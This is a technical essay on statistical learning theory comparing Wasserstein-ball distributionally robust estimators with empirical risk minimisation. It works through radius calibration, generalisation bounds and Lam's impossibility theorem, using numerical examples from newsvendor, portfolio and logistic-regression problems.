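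For T = 99 and δ = 0.05, the correction is the 95th smallest error. If the new task is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. So with probability at least 95 percent, the new task's error is no larger than the correction and the ball contains P. By the coverage argument, the worst-case loss is then an exact upper bound on the expected loss under P.

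This probability is an average over tasks, so it can be too low for one kind of task and too high for another. The statistician also has to know the true distributions of the past tasks, or a reliable upper bound on the distances. A single data set provides neither, so she would usually have to simulate the tasks.

Calibration removes loose constants but not the curse of dimensionality, because the radius is still calibrated to the distance to P. A learned model may be much closer to P than the sample is, but the optimisation usually replaces the model with a finite set of scenarios, and the nearest-sample argument applies to those too.

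Guo tests the method at a target of 95 percent on two problems. In the newsvendor problem, a missing unit costs four times as much as an unsold one. This test uses five families of demand distributions, 20 to 500 samples per task and 25,000 test tasks. The portfolio problem has five assets, 25 samples per task and 4,000 test tasks. "Coverage" in the table is the share of tasks in which the ball contained P, according to a numerical estimate of the distance.

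| Centre and radius | Newsvendor coverage | Newsvendor radius | Portfolio coverage | Portfolio radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical, bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.48 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Learned, uncorrected | 95.6% | 9.98 | 80.9% | 0.130 |
| Learned, split-conformal | 95.5% | 9.96 | 95.3% | 0.138 |
| Learned, fixed | 99.1% | 26.56 | 100% | 1.119 |

The portfolio results show that a certificate can be valid even when the ball does not contain P. The bootstrap ball never contained P, yet the certificates of all four methods were valid in every task. The split-conformal radius was nearly five times the bootstrap radius but did not detectably reduce the excess risk. The portfolio coverage figures are rough because the approximate distance differed from the exact one by about 25 percent on average in a check of ten cases.

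In the newsvendor problem, the radius cannot affect the decision. The loss has the same Lipschitz constant, 4, for every order quantity, so the ball adds 4ρ to every worst-case loss. The split-conformal radius adds about 40 to the certificate and leaves the order unchanged. Validation by performance therefore cannot help choose a radius, and all seven candidate radii tied in Guo's validation tasks. The learned centre does affect the order, and its average excess risk was 1.22, compared with 0.68 for the empirical distribution.

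Coverage also ranged from 84 to 98 percent across groups of newsvendor tasks, and it fell much further when the new tasks were not exchangeable with the old ones. In a separate experiment, Guo used a model that predicts the distribution from side information. Its split-conformal balls had an estimated coverage of 94.7 percent on familiar conditions, 76.2 percent on unusually high values of the side information, and 19.4 percent when the model was deliberately wrong. On a sequence with an abrupt change, a version that keeps adjusting the radius as data arrive covered 94.9 percent of the time points, while a fixed correction covered 59.3 percent.

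The main test on real financial data had only 12 calibration tasks. The corrected radius is infinite because the required position, ⌈13 × 0.95⌉ = 13, exceeds the number of tasks. A 95 percent guarantee needs at least 19 tasks.

The same ranking argument could calibrate the certificate directly. For each past task, we could record the smallest radius beyond which the certificate stays valid, and use it in place of the distance to P. Guo notes that a radius calibrated for the certificate can be smaller than one calibrated for coverage, but that it is specific to the loss and the set of decisions. The portfolio results suggest that the radius could be much smaller.

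### Learned step sizes

The gap between theory and practice is especially wide in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (Ranjan, Park and Stellato, 2026). A first-order method minimises a function by taking steps based on its gradients, and its speed depends on the step sizes. The aim is to learn step sizes that work well on new problems. Each data point is itself an optimisation problem, and the loss measures how far the method is from the solution after K steps.

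They summarise each run of the method by the inner products of K + 2 vectors (the gradients and the initial error) and by K + 1 function values. The Wasserstein ball is a ball of distributions over these summaries, whose dimension is

$$d=\frac{(K+2)(K+3)}2+K+1.$$

For ten steps, d = 89. Their theorem gives a radius of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)+k\log(1+2ND)}{N}\right)^{1/d}+\frac{2L}N,$$

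where k is the number of step sizes and other parameters to learn, D is the diameter of the set of allowed values, and L measures how strongly a run depends on them. With d = 89, halving the leading term takes about $6\times10^{26}$ times as many training problems, even ignoring the logarithm.

This radius depends on the size of the hypothesis class, unlike the radius in the usual coverage argument. Changing the step sizes changes every run, which moves both the true distribution of summaries and the centre of the ball, so the ball may contain the true distribution for one choice of step sizes but not for another. The proof therefore covers the parameter set with a grid, which adds the term with k, and rounding to the grid adds the 2L/N. In this case the class has little effect on the radius, because doubling the numerator of the fraction raises the leading term by less than 1 percent.

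At the prescribed radius, with high probability, the true loss is at most the smallest training loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. It is also at most the best guarantee obtainable from a worst-case design, which is chosen for the worst problem in the whole class.

Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's radius can be too conservative, and they choose theirs by cross-validation. The worst-case loss still bounds the loss under every distribution in the ball, but the theorem no longer gives a probability that the ball contains the true distribution.

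Even so, the learned methods did well in the experiments. On logistic regression problems like those in training, ERM solved the most problems at every accuracy, and the robust method came between ERM and the worst-case design. On test problems made different from the training problems by rescaling the features, the robust method solved every problem to a relative accuracy of 0.001, while ERM solved almost none. In a similar LASSO test, the ERM step sizes appeared to diverge on a few problems, while the robust ones did not. These comparisons support using a ball under distribution shift, but they do not test how its radius should shrink with N.

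### Random quadratic objectives

Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026) derive a slow and a fast radius for the same problem in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*. The decision x is a vector of n non-negative weights that sum to one, and the loss is $x^\top Qx$ for a random symmetric matrix Q. Portfolio choice and the search for the heaviest group of mutually connected vertices in a graph both have this form. In their graph experiments they set the radius by hand, so only the proofs support the fast rate.

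The loss is linear in Q. If distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the entries, the worst-case loss for a ball of any order is

$$x^\top\bar Qx+\rho\|x\|^2,$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the sampled matrices. A symmetric matrix has d = n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, so the coverage argument gives a radius of order $N^{-1/d}$. For n = 10 and N = 10,000, d is 55 and $N^{-1/d}$ is about 0.85.

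Bomze and colleagues then announce a radius of order $N^{-2}$. This must be a slip, since the average of N independent matrices has an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. Their theorem in fact has

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{2c\log(1/\delta)}N},$$

where P satisfies a transport inequality of the kind Gao uses, with τ = 2c. As printed, it bounds the training loss minus the true loss, which is the wrong way round for a certificate. Applying the proof to −Q fixes this.

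A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only a decision fixed in advance. Suppose the true mean of Q is zero and the noise is Gaussian, with variance 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which is one of the paper's main models and has c = 2. For δ = 0.05, the radius ρ is about $3.46/\sqrt N$. Putting all the weight on item i gives a worst-case loss equal to the i-th diagonal entry of $\bar Q$ plus ρ, which is negative with probability about 0.7 percent. With 1,000 items, at least one of these losses is negative in more than 99.9 percent of samples. The robust decision then has a negative certificate, although its true loss is zero.

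To cover the chosen decision, the bound must hold for all x at once. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$x^\top(\mathbb{E}[Q]-\bar Q)x\ \le\ \|x\|^2\,\|\mathbb{E}[Q]-\bar Q\|_F,$$

where the last norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A radius at least as large as that norm is therefore enough. In the Gaussian model it is typically about $\sqrt{2d/N}$, or 0.105 for n = 10 and N = 10,000.

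Their last theorem has the same form, $\sqrt{d/N}$ plus a confidence term, if the noise has Gaussian-like tails. Another version covers heavier tails, including those of Wishart matrices, which violate the transport inequality. It is again stated for a single direction, but its proof uses a bound over all directions, which the certificate needs. The square-root rate is therefore right, but the constant depends on the number of matrix entries. For large n, the constant can be improved in the Gaussian model, where the largest eigenvalue of the error is only about $2\sqrt{n/N}$ and a radius of that size is enough.

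## The same problem under empirical risk minimisation theory

Empirical risk minimisation theory can also give a certificate for a linear classifier, without using Wasserstein balls. Suppose we have N = 40,000 labelled points with ten features, every feature vector has Euclidean norm at most r = 1, and we consider weight vectors w of norm at most B = 10. The loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-t})$ at t = y⟨w, x⟩, and δ = 0.05.

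### The norm-based bound

The Rademacher bound in the opening section applies to losses between 0 and 1. Here t lies between −Br and Br, and the logistic loss at −t exceeds the loss at t by t, so the losses span a range of Br = 10, which multiplies the confidence term by Br. The remaining step is to bound the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

We can first remove the loss function. Fix all the random signs except the one at point i. Averaging over that sign leaves a supremum over pairs of weight vectors w and w′, and the loss at point i enters only through the difference between its values at w and w′. Since the logistic loss has Lipschitz constant 1, this difference is at most $|\langle w-w',x_i\rangle|$. Replacing the loss at point i by $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$ therefore cannot lower the average. Doing this for every point leaves only linear functions. This is the Ledoux–Talagrand contraction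 inequality, which *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* also uses for losses of this kind.

Linear functions have a Rademacher complexity of at most $Br/\sqrt N$, as the opening section showed. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class then satisfies

$$R(w)\le R_N(w)+\frac{Br}{\sqrt N}\Big(2+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

The added term is 0.16 in the example. It would be the same for a million features, as long as their norm stayed below 1.

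This depends on the Euclidean norm. If B limits the sum of the absolute weights and r limits each feature, the complexity is multiplied by $\sqrt{2\log(2n)}$ for n features, which is about 2.4 for ten features and 5.4 for a million. (*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* leaves out the 2.) If B limits the largest weight and r limits the sum of the absolute features, the factor is √n. The memorising regression with a billion features had this geometry.

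### A penalty from the standard theory

The bound adds 0.16 to every training loss, even when the fitted weights are small. She can fix this by applying it ten times, with B = 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and giving each application an eleventh of δ. Every w of norm above 0.01 then falls in a group whose limit B is at most twice its own norm. The added term is at most

$$\frac{2\|w\|}{\sqrt N}\Big(2+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(11/\delta)}\Big)\le0.037\,\|w\|.$$

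For smaller weights the logistic loss is almost linear, and the last eleventh of δ is enough to show that the same bound holds.

So 0.037 is a valid radius. With fixed labels, the worst-case loss over a $W_1$ ball of that radius is exactly $R_N(w)+0.037\|w\|$. This is an exact upper bound on the true loss for every $w$ in the class. Gao's theorem gives a similar figure, as expected, since his proof also groups losses by size.

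| Source of the bound | Added to the training loss if ‖w‖ = 1 | If ‖w‖ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, w fixed in advance | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Rademacher bound, one term for the class | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rademacher bound, grouped by norm | 0.037 | 0.37 |
| Gao's theorem for $W_1$ balls | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| Ball that contains P, constants set to one | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Grid theorem for norms from 1 to 10, constants set to one | 1.7 | 17 |

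The last two rows are useful only for comparing rates, because the true constants are unknown. The grid theorem is the fast bound of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues. Its radius is large here mainly because it grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest allowed norm. The exact bounds of Azizian and colleagues and of Le and Malick do not apply, because the class contains w = 0, whose loss is constant.

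The penalty can also improve the excess-risk bound. If the best weight vector has norm 1, the three-term split bounds the excess risk of the penalised estimator by 0.045, while the bound for ERM over the whole class is about 0.17. If the norm is 10, the bound for the penalised estimator is 0.45, and the bound for ERM is lower, at 0.24.

### What the worst-case derivation adds

Although the robust estimator is norm-penalised ERM in this problem, the Wasserstein ball gives the penalty weight a meaning. A weight of 0.037 protects against every change that moves the features by an average distance of at most 0.037 and leaves the labels unchanged. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the weight is the radius times the threshold. A statistician who knows how accurately she measures her features can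 use this interpretation to judge whether a penalty is reasonable.

The derivation also shows that the minimum of the training objective is a certificate, but only at a radius for which the upper bound has been proved. In this example, the proof used Rademacher complexity.

Protection against shift is easier to credit to the ball. As with Gao's $W_1$ theorem, adding the size of the shift to the radius keeps the certificate valid. A statistician could add the same amount to the standard theory's bound, but she would be computing it afterwards for a model she chose on other grounds. The robust estimator minimises this larger bound directly.

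The ball can also lead to new penalties. If changing a label has a finite transport cost κ, the robust support vector machine differs from the classical penalised one. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared the two on pairs of similar handwritten digits, training on 500 images and testing on 12,000. With linear classifiers, κ = 0.25 gave the best accuracy at every radius they tried. When they chose all parameters by cross-validation and used polynomial kernels, the robust machine raised accuracy on 3 versus 8 from 95.2 to 97.0 percent. With Gaussian kernels, it raised accuracy only from 97.0 to 97.2 percent.

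For neural networks, they bound the worst-case loss by the training loss plus the radius times the product of the layers' operator norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector). The bound assumes that labels are fixed and that the activations and the loss have Lipschitz constant 1. They use this product because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, but the resulting penalty is loose. Ten layers of norm 1.5 have a product of about 58, so even a radius of 0.037 would add 2.1 to the training loss.

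### Infinite VC dimension

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues say that their slow bound covers classes of infinite VC dimension, and the Rademacher bound above covers them too, even though the opening section stated that no estimator can learn such a class at a rate that holds for every distribution. For example, the signs of Gaussian-kernel hypotheses of norm at most 10 can produce any labelling of any finite set of points, but the feature vectors have length 1, so the added term is again 0.16.

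The argument behind the impossibility theorem shows why there is no contradiction. Suppose P is uniform on 2N points that the class can label in every way, and the labels are chosen by coin flips. After N samples, at least half the points are unseen. Any classifier learned from the samples errs on half of the unseen points on average, so its mean error is at least 1/4, whereas the best classifier in the class makes no errors. For each N, some labelling therefore gives a mean excess risk of at least 1/4. The difficult distribution changes with N, and the theorem uses the 0–1 loss.

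Suppose 80,000 such points are spaced evenly on an interval of length 1 and the loss is logistic. With t = y h(x), the loss is at least log 2 − t/2, its tangent at zero. Averaged over the random labels, the largest mean of t over the points that any h of norm at most 10 can achieve is at most about $10/\sqrt{80{,}000}=0.035$. The best logistic loss in the class is thus within 0.018 of log 2, which is the loss of the hypothesis that outputs zero everywhere. Some hypothesis in the class classifies every point correctly, but its outputs are so close to zero that its logistic loss is barely below log 2. A small excess logistic loss is therefore easy to achieve on this distribution, and it gives no useful guarantee about the number of errors.

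If we remove the limit on the norm, the logistic loss can go to zero, but only for very steep hypotheses. Neighbouring points with opposite labels are about 1/80,000 apart, so with the kernel used earlier (γ = 1/2), a hypothesis whose values at those points differ by 2 has a norm of at least 160,000. The robust excess-risk bound is proportional to the norm of the best hypothesis, so it is vacuous here. For a fixed P whose best hypothesis has a finite norm, the bound goes to zero, but no single rate works for every P.

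Light tails only ensure that the ball contains P at the prescribed radius, which makes the certificate valid even when the VC dimension is infinite. They don't exclude the difficult distribution, because all its points lie in a bounded interval. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because a valid upper bound can be large.

### Stability and algorithmic robustness

Other ways of avoiding VC dimension look at the algorithm instead of the class. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call an algorithm uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one training point changes the loss of the fitted model by at most β at every point. If the losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

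$$R(\hat h)\le R_N(\hat h)+2\beta+(4N\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The proof bounds the gap for the fitted model directly, without taking a supremum over the class. Replacing a training point with a fresh one changes the fitted loss by at most 2β, so the mean gap is at most 2β. The same replacement changes the gap by at most 4β + M/N, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a high-probability bound on how far the gap exceeds its mean.

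For the bound to shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, β has to be of order 1/N. Logistic regression with the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ has $\beta=r^2/(2\lambda N)$. With λ = 0.1 in the running example, the stability bound adds 0.14 to the training loss. The fitted weights then have norm at most 2.6, because w = 0 achieves an objective of log 2. The Rademacher bound for weights of that size adds only 0.042. The stability argument uses the curvature of the squared norm. The robust penalty ρ‖w‖ has no curvature along w, so the stability bound does not carry over to it directly.

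Stability has a clearer advantage for methods that don't search a class by minimising training error. Bousquet and Elisseeff point to k-nearest-neighbour classification, whose search space has infinite VC dimension. Removing one training point can change the prediction at a new point only if the removed point is among the k nearest, which has probability k/N by symmetry. This bounds the average change, a weaker form of stability, and Rogers and Wagner had used that idea in 1978. In *Almost-Everywhere Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Error*, Kutin and Niyogi (2002) proved that a version called training stability is necessary and sufficient for learnability in the standard distribution-free model.

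Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, start from a different property, closer in spirit to a Wasserstein ball. Divide the sample space into K cells. The algorithm is robust with constant ε if the fitted loss differs by at most ε between a training point and any other point in the same cell. Their bound is

$$|R(\hat h)-R_N(\hat h)|\le\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\log2+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

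Moving probability within cells changes the expected loss by at most ε. The square-root term accounts for the difference between each cell's true probability and its share of the sample. Xu and Mannor show that support vector machines, the lasso and feed-forward networks are robust in this sense, and that a weaker version of the property is necessary and sufficient for generalisation.

The formula does not include the hypothesis class, but K grows exponentially with the number of features. In the running example, cells of diameter 1 give ε = 1 for a weight vector of norm 1. Covering the unit ball in ten dimensions with such cells, separately for each label, takes at least 2,048 of them, and the bound adds about 1.35. The bound is therefore useless, since the loss of this weight vector varies by at most 1. Cells of diameter 0.5 make the bound worse, because their number rises above two million.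 The best choice of cell size gives a rate of about $N^{-1/(n+2)}$ for n features, slightly slower than the rate at which a Wasserstein ball can shrink while containing P. Both arguments depend on the size of the sample space instead of the size of the class.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) largely replaces K with the number of cells that contain training points, though K remains inside a logarithm. This can make the bound much tighter for clustered data, but it helps little when most points occupy a cell of their own. It also leaves the ε term unchanged, as *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes.

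### Lam's impossibility theorem

None of these bounds shows that a robust estimator has a lower true loss than ERM. For smooth problems with many samples and a fixed number of parameters, the impossibility theorem of Lam, described earlier, shows that on average it does not. For this theorem, the true loss must be twice differentiable at the best parameter θ*, with zero gradient and a matrix H of second derivatives that has no negative eigenvalues. The estimator must also respond smoothly to the data and the radius:

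$$\hat\theta_{\rm rob}-\theta^*=\frac{Y_N}{\sqrt N}+\rho K+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $Y_N$ converges to a normal vector Y with mean zero and K is a fixed vector with $K^\top HK>0$. ERM is the case ρ = 0.

The proof distinguishes the same three rates for the radius as Blanchet, Murthy and Si. At the middle rate, ρ = a/√N, a Taylor expansion gives

$$N\big[R(\hat\theta_{\rm rob})-R(\theta^*)\big]\ \to\ \tfrac12Y^\top HY+\tfrac{a^2}2K^\top HK+a\,K^\top HY.$$

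The term $\tfrac12Y^\top HY$ is the limit for ERM. The middle term is a positive constant. The last term has mean zero conditional on $\tfrac12Y^\top HY$, because Y and −Y are equally likely and give the same value of $\tfrac12Y^\top HY$. The middle and last terms are the bias and variability that make the robust estimator no better than ERM on average. Lam extends the theorem to constrained problems and to Bayesian methods.

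His corollary for $W_1$ balls covers losses that are convex in the data, with K equal to $-H^{-1}$ times the gradient of the Lipschitz constant. For logistic regression, suppose x is uniform on the unit sphere in n = 10 dimensions and the logistic model is correct, with a best weight vector w* of norm 1. ERM's mean excess risk is then about n/(2N), or 0.000125 at N = 40,000, and a radius of only 0.0024 doubles it.

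The radius of 0.037 that gave the certificate is about fifteen times larger, and at that radius the robust estimator is w = 0 in nearly every sample. Its excess risk is 0.012, about a hundred times ERM's. Its certificate is log 2, or 0.693, which is lower than the ERM solution's 0.718, as the method intends. But the ERM solution has the lower true loss, at 0.681. Lam thinks the true loss is the natural way to compare solutions, but accepts that someone facing high stakes may care more about a reliable upper bound.

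The theorem does not apply if w* = 0, because the norm is not differentiable there. In that case the labels are pure noise, and the robust estimator with this radius is almost always exactly 0.

### Small samples, low variance and shifted data

Lam lists situations that the theorem leaves open. With few samples, the noise in the ERM weights can be as large as w*, and shrinking the weights helps. In the logistic example with N = 400, ERM's mean excess risk is roughly 0.0125, about the same as that of w = 0. Halving the ERM weights would cut this to about 0.006. At N = 40,000, the best constant factor is about 0.99, and it lowers the mean excess risk by only about 1 percent. This fits Lam's remark that ridge regression can reduce the mean excess risk by an amount of order $1/N^2$, which is negligible compared with $1/N$.

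The digit experiments, with 784 pixels per image and 500 training images, are also far from the large-sample limit, and in them the penalised and robust classifiers both beat the unpenalised one over a wide range of radii. Lam adds problems with many parameters and sparse solutions, where the lasso does well, and some inventory problems, where other estimators beat ERM at every sample size.

*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* makes the case for robustness when the best hypothesis has a loss that hardly varies. For a chi-squared ball of radius η, which penalises the standard deviation of the losses as described earlier, the paper proves that, with high probability and up to a small rounding error,

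$$R(\hat h_{\rm rob})\le\min_{h\in H}\Big\{R(h)+2\sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell_h)}\Big\}+\tfrac{19}6M\eta,$$

where M is the range of the losses. The radius η must be at least 18/N times a logarithm that contains the covering number of the class, so it is of order k log N/N for k parameters. If the best hypothesis has zero variance, its excess-risk bound shrinks almost like 1/N. Lam's theorem doesn't contradict this, because the example in which ERM is provably slower, the three-point median problem described earlier, is not smooth enough.

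In the logistic problem the loss at w* does vary, so the bound shrinks only like $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, even though ERM's excess risk is of order 1/N. The constants also make the bound too large to be useful at this sample size. For weights of norm up to 10, the terms without the variance already add up to about 1, which is more than the loss of w = 0.

The paper also compares bounds for absolute-error regression with bounded noise. The leading term of the robust estimator's bound depends on the size of the noise, while that of the ERM bound also depends on the size of the weights and features. The comparison does not prove that ERM is worse, because both bounds are upper bounds and the paper calls its ERM bound naive.

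On real classification data, the paper finds that the robust estimator improves accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduces it on common ones. One data set records where an HIV enzyme cuts proteins, with 50,960 features, 6,590 observations and only 1,360 positive cases. A theorem that assumes a fixed number of parameters and a sample size that grows without bound has little bearing on such a problem. By contrast, for linear regression with a correct model and normal errors, the paper finds that its estimator is as accurate as ERM in the limit, because the loss is uncorrelated with its gradient, so K = 0 and the ball causes no shift.

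These comparisons all assume that the test data come from P. Suppose instead that, in the logistic example with 40,000 samples, each test point's features move by 0.1 in the direction that hurts the ERM classifier most. ERM's expected loss then rises from 0.681 to about 0.731. The robust estimator's loss stays at 0.693, but that is because it gives both labels equal probability at every point. The step-size experiments of Ranjan and colleagues are more encouraging, because the robust method kept solving rescaled problems on which ERM failed.
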